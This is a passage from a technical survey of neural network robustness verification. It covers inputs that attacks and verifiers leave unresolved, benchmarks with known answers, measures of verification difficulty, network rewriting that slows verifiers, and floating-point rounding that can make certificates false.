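| Convolutional, linear-bound training, 0.1 | 249 | 27 (11%) | 171 | 16% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training, 0.1 | 572 | 71 (12%) | 638 | 11% |
| Convolutional, linear-bound training, 0.2 | 645 | 114 (18%) | 796 | 14% |
| Convolutional, linear-bound training, 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 (21%) | 1,233 | 25% |
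| Convolutional, linear-bound training, 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 (43%) | 2,327 | 42% |

Most of the unresolved images were robust in every row, as expected from the first argument. But that argument's first premise is false here, because PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the vulnerable images. The misses were also concentrated among the unresolved images, as expected from the second argument. In the first row, 16% of the unresolved images were vulnerable, compared with 0.3% of the survivors.

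On two CIFAR-10 networks, the share of unresolved inputs that turned out to be vulnerable is higher than in every row of the table except the last. On a convolutional network at 2/255, PGD and the earlier certificates left 536 images unresolved. The solver found counterexamples for 161 of them (30%), certified about 339 and timed out on 36. On a residual network at 8/255, PGD and the earlier certificates left 200 images unresolved, of which 77 turned out to be vulnerable, about 92 were robust and 31 remained unresolved.

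The PGD attacks in these tests were probably weaker than those used today. Tjeng and colleagues used a single random start in their analysis of the misses, while a serious test now uses many starts or a full AutoAttack run. The vulnerable share is therefore likely lower among inputs that survive a modern attack than among the inputs PGD missed in these tests.

The hardest network for their solver was the one that Raghunathan and colleagues had trained with a semidefinite bound. PGD and the original certificates left 2,326 of its images unresolved at radius 0.1. With 20 minutes per image, the solver found counterexamples for 285 of these and certified 768, so 27% of the images it settled were vulnerable. That proportion could be different among the remaining 1,273, since they were the hardest to settle.

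Tjeng and colleagues also simplified a copy of this network by setting the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second layer's to zero, then rescaling the rest. On the copy, the solver timed out on 3.2% of images instead of 16.5%. It certified 82% of images, up from 69%, while the share that were misclassified or had a known counterexample rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. If most of the images that timed out on the original network had been vulnerable, we would expect many more counterexamples on the copy. This suggests that most of those images were robust, but doesn't prove it, because the copy computes a slightly different function.

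Changing the solver gives a similar comparison. On the first network in the table, the free solver Cbc left 52 images open within the time limit. Gurobi, the commercial solver used for the main results, settled all of them, and 8 (15%) were vulnerable. GLPK, a slower free solver, left 380 open, of which 88 (23%) were vulnerable. These shares are close to the ones in the table, though these images had not necessarily survived PGD.

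### Why the misses are close to the radius

Tjeng and colleagues tested four networks of the same design, trained for radii 0.1 to 0.4, and sorted the vulnerable images by their distance to the nearest counterexample. PGD was very successful when this distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached the test radius. At the same distance, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii.

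They attribute this to PGD's starting point, because PGD succeeds only if its steps lead from there to a counterexample. When the nearest counterexample is just inside the edge of the box, counterexamples usually take up less of the box and can be reached from fewer starting points. But on a linear classifier, PGD reaches the worst corner from any starting point, even if that corner is the only place where the answer is wrong.

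Verifiers also tend to have trouble when the nearest counterexample is close to the test radius, but with robust inputs. Suppose the radius is 0.1 and the frog's nearest counterexample is at 0.101. The frog is robust, but its minimum margin is probably small enough that a slightly loose lower bound falls below zero. If the nearest counterexample were at 0.099, the frog would be vulnerable and PGD would be likely to miss it. Many unresolved inputs may therefore be borderline cases that would switch between robust and vulnerable if the radius changed by a few per cent.

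Tjeng and colleagues also warn that a developer could train a network so that as many of its counterexamples as possible were just inside the radius. The network would look robust to PGD but still be vulnerable on the corresponding inputs.

### What newer tools found among open inputs

The 2026 contest allows a comparison with a more recent attack. SuperSimple runs PGD and linear bounds without any search, so the problems it leaves open are similar to unresolved inputs. It settled at least one problem on 16 benchmarks, settled nothing on another, and did not enter the remaining seven. We exclude SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU from the 16 because their problems are artificial. On the other 14, α,β-CROWN found only 19 more counterexamples than SuperSimple, out of nearly a thousand, so SuperSimple missed about 2%. α,β-CROWN also proved roughly a thousand problems that SuperSimple had left open,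 so about 2% of the open problems that α,β-CROWN settled were vulnerable.

This figure is probably too low for the whole group. α,β-CROWN can also miss counterexamples, and the problems it left open may include a larger share of vulnerable ones. Many of the problems also don't involve images.

The benchmarks in the previous section show the same pattern. All the safeNLP problems that SuperSimple left open were robust, as were at least 58 of the 64 YOLO problems it left open. The vision transformer benchmark is the best test of a strong attack, because its images had already survived PGD with 1,000 restarts. If α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs are correct, at least 61.5% of the 200 images were robust.

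More restarts explain part of the difference from the 2017 results, since each one gives the attack another chance to find a counterexample. The inputs still unresolved after so many restarts are mostly robust, and the rest are vulnerable inputs for which almost no starting point leads to a counterexample. The newer results also use different networks and radii, which may account for some of the difference.

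### Searching over units instead of pixels

PGD searches for counterexamples by following the gradient through the pixel values. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces BaB-Attack, which looks for the remaining counterexamples by searching over the on and off settings of the network's units.

The search can reach a promising pattern of settings even when no gradient leads there. In the dip example, where PGD never left the flat part, fixing the last unit to "on" would restrict the search to the dip.

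Mixed-integer solvers can search this way, but they are slow and work only on small networks or easy problems. BaB-Attack uses branch and bound, computes the bounds on a GPU, and guides the search with information from attacks that need less compute. An attack can use the bounds to choose the cases most likely to contain a counterexample, and it can stop as soon as it finds one, without covering the remaining cases.

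In the talk slides *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang describes the test inputs as ones that no verifier could certify and that had survived both AutoAttack and 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts, or half a million PGD steps per image. BaB-Attack, the method presented in the talk, still found counterexamples for some of these inputs, and it was faster and succeeded more often than a standard mixed-integer solver.

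Even very strong attacks on the pixels therefore leave some vulnerable inputs in the unresolved group. The number of BaB-Attack's successes is only a lower limit on the number of such inputs, because the method can also run out of time before it reaches the right pattern, which leaves the input unresolved. Its developers have since added it to α,β-CROWN, so some of the counterexamples α,β-CROWN finds after PGD fails may come from this kind of search.

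### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can also build networks for which they know beforehand whether certain inputs are robust. SoundnessBench contains vulnerable inputs on which PGD fails to find adversarial examples, and VeriStress-GT, from Troxell and colleagues, contains robust inputs that are hard to certify.

In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the SoundnessBench networks to misclassify planted points and correctly classify the points PGD tried. To keep each planted point away from the original input, they changed every input value by at least a set fraction of the radius.

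Ordinary training does not select for counterexamples that are hard to find. Adversarial training may come closer to doing so, because it removes the counterexamples that PGD can find and leaves the others.

Newer tools can find many of the hidden counterexamples. In the 2026 version of the benchmark, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples that SuperSimple's PGD had missed for at least 45 of the 60 problems.

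SoundnessBench also tests a premise of the second argument, that a verifier never certifies a vulnerable input. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT by checking whether these verifiers certified problems with planted counterexamples. Such a bug can cause a verifier to certify some vulnerable inputs that the attack missed, which leaves fewer vulnerable inputs among the unresolved ones.

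VeriStress-GT has 225 problems from nine constructions. Each construction is meant to guarantee robustness by a short mathematical argument that doesn't depend on any verifier. The table gives the reason for robustness and the number of problems certified within 600 seconds on a server without a GPU.

| Construction | Why the input is robust | Problems | Certified by α,β-CROWN | Most certified by any one tool |
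|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact radius | an exact solver finds the smallest vulnerable radius, and the test radius is below it | 31 | 19 | 27 |
| Constant on the box | the first layers send the whole region to a single point | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exclusive pairs | at least one unit in every pair is always on | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Input corners | the wrong classes score highest at corners, which the designers check | 22 | 19 | 19 |
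| Contracting layers | every convolutional layer shrinks the change | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Paired biases | ReLU(s + b) ≥ ReLU(s + c) whenever b > c | 46 | 36 | 36 |
| Softmax attention | the output cannot move far enough to change the answer | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Linear attention | one part of the input always gets most of the weight | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Polynomial networks | a numerical search finds no counterexample | 22 | 16 | 16 |

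The exclusive pairs show how an easy proof can be hard for a verifier to find. The inputs to the two units in a pair are γ + t and γ − t, where t depends on the picture and γ is a small positive number. The inputs add up to 2γ, so the larger one is at least γ. The correct class's score is the smallest of these larger values over all pairs, and every other class scores zero, so the margin is at least γ for every picture. But if t runs from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.1, each unit is unstable. A relaxation that treats the two units separately allows both to be off, which would make the margin zero. PyRAT certified all 14 of these problems, but Marabou certified only 2.

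The paired biases cause the same difficulty in convolutional networks. The two units receive the same number s with different constants added, so the difference between their outputs is never negative. A verifier that doesn't track that the units share s may compute a negative lower bound for this difference. Hundreds of such errors can add up to more than the small positive constant that makes the input robust.

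In the exact-radius problems, the test radius ranges from 50% to 99.999% of the smallest vulnerable radius. The networks have at most 100 units in each of two hidden layers, yet α,β-CROWN still failed on 12 of 31 problems.

In total, α,β-CROWN certified 193 problems and timed out on 32. NeuralSAT certified 188, PyRAT 160, Marabou 122 and nnenum 102, though some of those tools do not support every type of network. Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum together declared eight problems vulnerable. Troxell and colleagues attribute these results mainly to numerical tolerances.

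The label "provably robust" is only partly justified for the polynomial networks. Their designers placed each input near a known point on the boundary between two classes, then searched the region numerically from 50 random starting points for other parts of the boundary. They kept the input if the search found none. This search is a form of attack, so its failure doesn't prove that the input is robust. α,β-CROWN certified 16 of the 22 inputs, but the other 6 remain unresolved.

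That leaves 26 timeouts on problems with a real proof of robustness. A timeout is weak evidence that an input is vulnerable, since robust inputs can time out in very small networks. But VeriStress-GT's main set contains no vulnerable problems, so it can't show what share of timeouts in ordinary networks occur on robust inputs.

### What a small miss rate means for recent networks

We can apply the formula to the six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for certification, whose results Ladner and colleagues report. The table covers the four CIFAR-10 networks. We assume that α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every correctly classified image that it neither certified nor timed out on. The last three columns give the share of timeouts that would be vulnerable if the attack and the search together missed 1%, 2% or 5% of all vulnerable images.

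| Network | Counterexamples found | Timeouts | 1% missed | 2% missed | 5% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 1,092 | 658 | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 1,076 | 1,433 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 2,036 | 134 | 15% | 31% | 80% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 2,182 | 132 | 17% | 34% | 87% |

At 2/255, most of the timeouts are robust at any of these miss rates. At 8/255, there are many more vulnerable images and far fewer timeouts, so if attacks missed 5% of vulnerable images, most of the timeouts would be vulnerable. The miss rate for CNN-7 at 8/255 can't be above about 6%, because all the missed images must be among its 134 timeouts.

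The true miss rates are unknown. The contest comparison gave a miss rate of about 2% for PGD alone, and the search in α,β-CROWN should find some of the counterexamples that PGD misses. But most of the contest problems did not involve image inputs to networks like these.

This also helps compare the two networks at 2/255, where the wider one has 5.76 points less verified accuracy. Almost the same number of counterexamples were found for both, so if their miss rates are equal, the number missed is almost the same too. The wider network would then have about 2 points more true robust accuracy than CNN-7. To cancel that lead, the verifier would have to miss about 200 more vulnerable images on the wider network. This is possible, since the verifier probably gets through fewer cases per image there, but the miss rate on that network would have to be at least 15%.

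### What random samples add

A tester can also draw random pictures from the allowed region and run the network on each. If counterexamples fill a fraction p of the region's volume, the chance that n independent, evenly distributed samples all miss them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If counterexamples fill about 3 millionths of the region, a million random samples have a 5% chance of missing them all. So if all million samples are classified correctly, we can say with 95% confidence that counterexamples fill no more than about 3 millionths of the region. Ten million correctly classified samples would lower this limit to about 0.3 millionths.

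The limit never reaches zero, and one counterexample is enough to make an input vulnerable. An input can be vulnerable even when counterexamples fill almost none of the volume, as the linear classifier for CIFAR-10 from the opening section shows. Suppose each of its 3,072 weights has an absolute value of 0.05 and the picture's margin is 4. The worst change at 8/255 lowers the margin by 4.8, so the picture is vulnerable, and PGD finds a counterexample at once. A random change moves some pixel values in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so the effects mostly cancel. The margin typically changes by about 0.05, and the chance that it falls by 4 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁹. Random sampling would almost certainly find no counterexample, even with as many samples as a computer could ever run.

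For the same reason, random samples that cause no mistakes are much weaker evidence of robustness than a failed PGD attack. Sampling does measure how often random noise of that size would cause a mistake, which matters if the expected disturbance comes from a noisy camera rather than an attacker.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 contest, uses samples as evidence of robustness. It spreads points evenly over the region, improves the most promising ones by numerical optimisation, and returns "robust" if none of the outputs it reaches breaks the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them in the regular track, and the organisers counted two incorrect results among all its answers. Several of its benchmarks in that track have fewer than ten input dimensions, which samples cover much better than a photograph's 3,072. Even on those benchmarks,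 an input with only a "robust" answer from SobolBox would be unresolved, because the answer is not a certificate.

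## What makes an input hard to settle

On the same network and at the same radius, a verifier may settle one input in a second and time out on the next. Troxell and colleagues looked for measurable traits behind such differences and combined five of them into a Difficulty Profile. A tester can compute the profile for any problem (a network, an input and a radius) without looking inside a verifier. The researchers tested and dropped 22 other measures, mostly because they were only weakly related to running times and timeouts. One was the number of weights, which does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones.

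### The five measures

Three of the measures come from sampling. The program draws points xᵢ from the allowed region, some evenly and some biased towards its boundary, and computes the margin and its gradient at each. The other two measures use interval bounds.

The smallest sampled margin is

m = min M(xᵢ), the minimum running over the sampled points.

A small positive m suggests that a counterexample may be close, and a negative m means that sampling has already found one. But m can be far above the true minimum when the input has many pixels. The margin of the linear CIFAR-10 classifier from the previous section can fall from 4 to −0.8, yet a million evenly spread samples would give an m of about 3.75.

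The relative gap compares m with L, the lower bound from interval propagation:

G = (m − L) / (|m| + η),

where η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If m is positive, G is above 1 exactly when L is negative, which is when intervals fail to certify the input. Dividing by m makes G comparable between networks, since multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it. The division also means that G mixes two traits, a loose bound and a small margin. If m is 0.2 and L is −0.8, G is 5. If both numbers are 0.18 lower, the bound is just as loose, but G is 50.

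The unstable fraction, U, is the share of units that are unstable. A ReLU unit is unstable if its interval range crosses zero, and a smooth unit is unstable if its slope varies by more than a set threshold. Interval ranges are wide, so U can include units that a tighter bound would show to be stable.

The measure of local behaviours is

A = log(number of distinct rounded gradients).

The margin of a ReLU network consists of linear pieces, each with a single gradient. The program divides each sampled gradient by the fastest rate at which the margin can change in the region, rounds every entry to a grid, and counts the different results. This count stands in for the number of linear functions needed to approximate the margin over the whole region. For smooth networks with n inputs, Troxell and colleagues prove that the logarithm of that number is at most about

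n · log(1 + √(2b/τ)),

where b describes how quickly the gradient changes and τ is the width of the grid. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST image and b equal to τ, the limit is about 10³⁰⁰ pieces. A sample can't reveal more pieces than it has points, so with 1,000 points A is never above 6.9.

The last measure is the effective dimension of the gradient:

D = average of (Σ|gⱼ|)² / (Σgⱼ² + η),

where the gⱼ are the entries of the gradient at a sampled point, one per input value. Suppose the gradient is spread evenly over r pixels, with the value g at each. Ignoring η, the top of the fraction is (rg)² and the bottom is rg², so D = r. If the whole gradient is on one pixel, D = g²/g² = 1. Uneven gradients fall in between. With a value of 10 at one pixel and 1 at a hundred others, D is 110²/200, or about 60.

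The effective dimension D matters because every pixel may change by ε at once. Near a given point, the margin can fall by about ε · Σ|gⱼ|, where gⱼ is the margin's gradient with respect to pixel j. This equals ε√D times the gradient's Euclidean length, so the margin can fall about 32 times as far when the gradient is spread evenly over 1,024 pixels as when a gradient of the same length is confined to one pixel.

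The table gives all five measures for the one-variable network with margin 0.2 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x), assuming many evenly spread samples.

| Measure | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sampled margin, m | 0.2 | a quarter of the samples reach the true minimum |
| Relative gap, G | 5 | the interval bound is −0.8 |
| Unstable fraction, U | 1 | both units are unstable |
| Local behaviours, A | 0.69 | the gradient takes two values, 0 and 1 |
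| Effective dimension, D | 0.25 | the gradient is 0 on three-quarters of the region |

This margin has three linear pieces, but A counts only two because both flat pieces have a gradient of 0.

The profile can't show whether an input is robust. In the dip example, where the margin is 0.5 except in a tiny square, samples that miss the dip give m = 0.5, A = 0 and D = 0, and G is only 2. The dip network looks easier than the one-variable network on all four measures, although only the dip network has a counterexample.

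### How the measures relate to timeouts

Troxell and colleagues computed the profile for all 345 problems from VeriStress-GT, MNIST_fc and oval21 on which they had run the five verifiers. They rated each measure by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen timeout has a higher value than a randomly chosen solved problem. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The margin should score below 0.5 if it is useful, since problems with small margins are harder.

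When the effective dimension was small, the unstable fraction had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. Troxell and colleagues suggest that splitting can quickly isolate the sensitive part when the margin depends on only a few input values. Instability alone doesn't make a problem hard to certify. All five verifiers certified all 50 VeriStress-GT problems with contracting layers, even though the benchmark's designers deliberately placed units near the point where they switch.

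Some of the other constructions separate the traits better. In the input-corner problems, A is 0 and D is close to 0, yet verifiers slow down or time out as G grows. Loose bounds can therefore make a problem hard even when its gradient is simple. In the exclusive pairs, G, U and D rise together, so those problems can't show which of the three matters most.

The pooled AUC has a similar weakness. It combines nine constructions and two older benchmarks, whose networks differ in many ways, so a measure could score well by distinguishing kinds of network even if it could not separate hard inputs from easy ones on the same network. Troxell and colleagues do not claim that the profile explains all the variation in running time, and they acknowledge that they repeated the runs with only a few seeds.

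### The hard problems in MNIST_fc and oval21

The last 16 problems in MNIST_fc have a relative gap of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the other 74. If the smallest sampled margin were 1, a gap of 200,000 would mean an interval bound of about −200,000. Troxell and colleagues conclude that loose interval bounds are probably the main obstacle. The benchmark's three networks have two, four and six layers (Li and Nguyen, 2025, *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*). If each of six layers widened the interval ranges eightfold, their width would grow by a factor of about 260,000, so the 16 problems may all belong to the deepest network.

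Loose intervals may not stop a modern verifier, though. In the earlier example of sums and differences, linear bounds stayed exact at any depth. A gap of 200,000 shows that intervals are useless on these problems, but α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds, and G doesn't measure how loose those are.

In oval21, at most two of the five verifiers certified each of problems 10 to 16. All seven problems have an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in MNIST_fc. Troxell and colleagues take this as a sign that the margin is sensitive in too many directions at once. Part of the difference comes from image size, because the effective dimension can't exceed the number of input values. An MNIST image has fewer than 1,000 input values, while a CIFAR-10 photograph has about 3,000. Relative to image size, the gradient could be spread just as widely in some MNIST_fc problems.

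### Making a network harder without changing its answers

All five measures treat difficulty as a property of the problem. Li and Nguyen's program ReluSplitter shows that difficulty also depends on how the network is written. It replaces a unit that is always on with unstable units that together compute the same output.

Suppose the unit's input z ranges from l to u. ReluSplitter picks a number t in between and creates two units,

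a = ReLU(z − t) and b = ReLU(t − z).

A unit in an added layer then computes ReLU(a − b + t). Since a − b always equals z − t, the result is ReLU(z), as before. The full version also multiplies the inputs of a and b by randomly chosen factors and divides by them afterwards.

In Li and Nguyen's example, z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The input z then runs from 3 to 7, so the original unit is stable. With t = 4.5, z − t runs from −1.5 to 2.5, so both new units, a and b, are unstable. This raises the number of unstable units in the layer from two to four and the number of on and off combinations from 4 to 16. Only about half of the 16 can occur, because a and b are never on together.

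A relaxation that treats a and b separately loses this fact. At z = 4.5 both units actually output 0, but the triangle relaxation allows each to output up to 0.94. The reconstructed value can then lie anywhere between 3.56 and 5.44, whereas the relaxation of the original unit gave exactly 4.5. The verifier can remove the error by splitting on a or b, but it may have to do this for every unit that ReluSplitter has replaced.

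Li and Nguyen tested the effect on contest problems that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes. They rewrote the first ReLU layer of each network and tripled the time limit. As a control, they made a second version with the same number of added units but no added instability. The table gives average running times as multiples of the time on the original network, along with the median for the split version.

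| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, average | Split, average | Split, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_fc | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST_fc | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| MNIST_fc | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| MNIST_fc | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| Residual networks | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
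| Residual networks | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

The medians are much lower than the averages because many of the problems were trivial, and loading software took up most of their running time. Harder problems tended to slow down more, but the most extreme slowdowns, up to 186 times the original time, typically came from easy problems that ReluSplitter made hard. The time limit caps the slowdown that can be measured on harder problems, so their true slowdowns may be larger.

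α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out on 55 rewritten problems from oval21 and the residual networks. Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute limit, and only 7 became solvable. The other 48 were solvable in under two minutes before the rewriting, although the rewritten networks give the same answer as the originals for every image. For a robust image among them, the rewriting would turn a certified input into an unresolved one.

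Size alone explains little of this, since the control versions mostly took about as long as the originals. The main exception is α,β-CROWN, which timed out on some control versions of the residual networks but solved both the originals and the split versions. Marabou ran 23% faster on the MNIST_fc control versions than on the originals, so rewriting a network can also make it easier to verify. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the split versions didn't slow α,β-CROWN down. These networks have five inputs, and a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the units, so extra unstable units matter much less.

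### Predicting which inputs will time out

A tester could save a lot of computing time by knowing in advance which inputs a verifier will fail on. Troxell and colleagues relate their measures to timeouts but don't train a predictor. Kaulen and colleagues built a classifier to stop runs that are unlikely to finish. It predicts timeouts on new problems, but it uses data on the verifier's progress during the run as well as the problem's traits.

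The same problem can be easy for one verifier and hard for another. König ran five CPU-based verifiers with their default settings on 2,500 MNIST problems with ReLU networks. At least one verifier settled 1,913 of them, but only 42 were settled by all five. At least one of three GPU-based verifiers certified 102 of 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems, but no problem was certified by all three.

König found that the stronger verifiers don't settle everything the weaker ones do, so these figures don't fit a single scale of difficulty. In the fully connected category of the 2022 contest, for instance, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other left open. A predictor based only on the problem's traits therefore can't be accurate for every verifier, and a tester would need to train a separate one for each.

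### Causes or correlates

Changing one trait at a time gives better evidence that the trait causes timeouts than an association between the two does. Troxell and colleagues did this with polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a fixed power (the degree) instead of applying ReLU. They placed each input 0.02 away from a known point on the boundary between two classes and set the test radius slightly below 0.02. They then ran α,β-CROWN on five problems per setting, with a 300-second limit on each.

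| What they varied | Values | Certified out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 to 16 | 5 at every value |
| Degree | 18, 20, 22 | 4, 3, 2 |
| Distance between the region and the known boundary point | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 5, 4, 1 |
| Number of inputs | 50 to 300 | 5 at every value |
| Number of hidden units | 50 to 500 | 5 at every value |

In these tests, a more complicated margin and a boundary closer to the region both led to timeouts, while a larger network did not. The certified problems took less than ten seconds on average at every setting, so the extra difficulty showed up almost entirely as timeouts. The evidence is limited because each setting had only five problems, and shrinking the distance also raised the test radius from 0.015 to 0.0199, which widens every range in the network. No one has proved that the inputs on which α,β-CROWN timed out are robust.

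ReluSplitter tests instability more cleanly because it leaves the function unchanged. The smallest sampled margin, the local behaviours and the effective dimension depend only on the function, so they stay the same. The interval bound doesn't change either. In the example, a lies between 0 and 2.5 and b between 0 and 1.5, so interval arithmetic gives a − b + 4.5 its original range of 3 to 7. Only the unstable units change, and the running time rises sharply on many problems. Instability therefore causes difficulty for verifiers that split on units.

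The Difficulty Profile can still miss this cause, because it uses the fraction of unstable units instead of their number. In Li and Nguyen's example, two of the three original units are unstable. After the rewriting, four of seven are, because the added layer contains three stable units. U falls from 0.67 to 0.57, while the number of combinations rises from 4 to 16. Troxell and colleagues chose the fraction to make networks of different sizes comparable, but the count is the better guide for comparing two versions of the same function.

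Networks can also be trained to have fewer unstable units, as Liu and colleagues (2025) did on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*. Their networks stayed easier to verify as the radius grew, unlike those trained with other methods. This agrees with the ReluSplitter results, but it is weaker evidence that instability causes the difficulty, because the training also tightened the bounds and changed the function the networks compute.

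The evidence is weakest for the effective dimension. It varies with image size, and none of these experiments changed it while holding the other traits fixed. A high value may be a reason to expect a timeout, but nobody has shown that lowering it would make an input easier to settle.

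## Inputs whose verdict depends on rounding

An input with a correct certificate can still be vulnerable to attack on a real computer, because the proof is usually about the network in exact arithmetic and a computer rounds the result of almost every calculation. This matters when the minimum margin is so close to zero that a tiny rounding error can change its sign.

### The exact network and the network as run

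Most networks run on 32-bit numbers, which hold 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 128, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so a computer that adds 0.000007 to 128 gets 128 again. Suppose the worst allowed change to the frog picture gives the scores

s(frog) = 128 + 0.000007 + 0.000007 − 128 and s(cat) = 0.000004.

In exact arithmetic the frog score is 0.000014 and the margin is 0.00001, so the picture is robust. A computer that adds from left to right loses both small terms. It gets a frog score of 0 and a margin of −0.000004, so it classifies the picture as "cat". If it adds 128 and −128 first, it gets the right margin. With 64-bit numbers, which are about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ apart near 128, the margin is positive in either order.

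Rounding can also make an increasing function decrease in places. SoftSign, a smooth alternative to ReLU, computes x/(1 + |x|), which never falls as x grows in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that the 32-bit version sometimes falls. A verifier that bounds SoftSign by its values at the two ends of a range could therefore miss an output slightly outside those bounds.

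Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum all assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. Most published verified accuracies therefore describe the network without rounding. Attacks run the network with rounding, so accuracy under attack describes the rounded network. The unresolved share is accuracy under attack minus verified accuracy, so it is calculated from figures for two slightly different networks.

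### Correct proofs and wrong answers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for pictures that a verifier certified and a real implementation got wrong. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The search had three steps:

1. Darken a certified picture until MIPVerify still certifies it but would refuse if the brightness factor fell by another 10⁻⁷.
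2. Find the allowed change that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Make tiny random changes to that altered picture, staying inside the region, until the network misclassifies it.

In an example that Jia and Rinard plotted, tiny changes of this kind did not switch any ReLU unit on or off, so the jumps in the scores came from rounding alone. They also tested five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard software library, and found that each had its own pattern of errors and needed its own counterexamples.

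They also proved that training cannot remove such inputs. If a continuous network is robust on at least one input of a class and doesn't assign every input to that class, then for any positive number we choose, some input has a minimum margin that is positive but smaller than that number. The proof doesn't show how many ordinary test images are that close to the boundary.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer that runs them. They added a small detector to an MNIST network trained by Wong and Kolter. The detector adds up constants, and the result varies with the precision or the order of addition. When the detector triggers, the network's accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%.

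The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ detects precision because it is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. One of the detectors for the order of addition adds 512 ones, then a number W, then −W, where W is so large that W + 1 rounds back to W. The result in that order is 512. If W comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed only if it certified none of them, since each network misclassifies nearly everything once its detector is triggered. All ten configurations failed on the precision detector. The table gives the results for the three networks that detect order. They also ran these networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images.

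| Network | Exact value of the sum | Value that triggers wrong answers | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order1 | 15 | anything but 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Order1 was easy to catch because the exact network already gives the wrong answers. On Order2 and Order3 the exact network behaves normally, so a certificate that holds for it can fail on a computer that adds in a different order. Something as minor as batch size can change the order. With PyTorch on a GPU, Order1 had 0.11% accuracy on images run one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

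None of the tested verifiers was therefore sound for every possible deployment, but the practical importance of this result is limited. None of the eight environments triggered Order3, so the failures on that network concern computers that might exist but were not among those tested. All the networks also had planted detectors, so the attack mainly concerns people who verify networks from untrusted suppliers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier adds in the same order and at the same precision as the deployed network. They do not offer a verifier that does this for real deployments, where the order may vary from run to run.

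### How often ordinary images are affected

Murray looked for false certificates on networks without planted detectors, using a certifier by Tobler and colleagues whose code is itself formally verified. This certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of Euclidean distance. It certifies a picture if

M(x) > L · ε,

where ε is here the greatest allowed Euclidean length of the change. This check is usually cautious, because the margin seldom falls as fast as L allows. Murray asked whether that caution leaves enough room for rounding errors.

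Rounding errors can make certificates false at extremely small radii. A search starting from test images found 30 false certificates on each of three networks, for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks (0.3 for MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), a PGD search over ordinary image files found no false certificates, though it could have missed some. The result may not carry over to α,β-CROWN, because a tighter verifier leaves less margin for rounding errors.

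Murray then altered the MNIST network's weights, adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and making the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. Near one million, however, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, and the rounding errors grew about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal radius. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On a CIFAR-10 network altered the same way, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

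### Counterexamples that don't exist

Verifiers can also report counterexamples for inputs that are robust. Troxell and colleagues tested some inputs at 0.999 times the exact radius, the smallest radius at which the network fails. Several verifiers reported counterexamples there, although none exist. Marabou made five of the eight false counterexample claims in the whole benchmark, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one.

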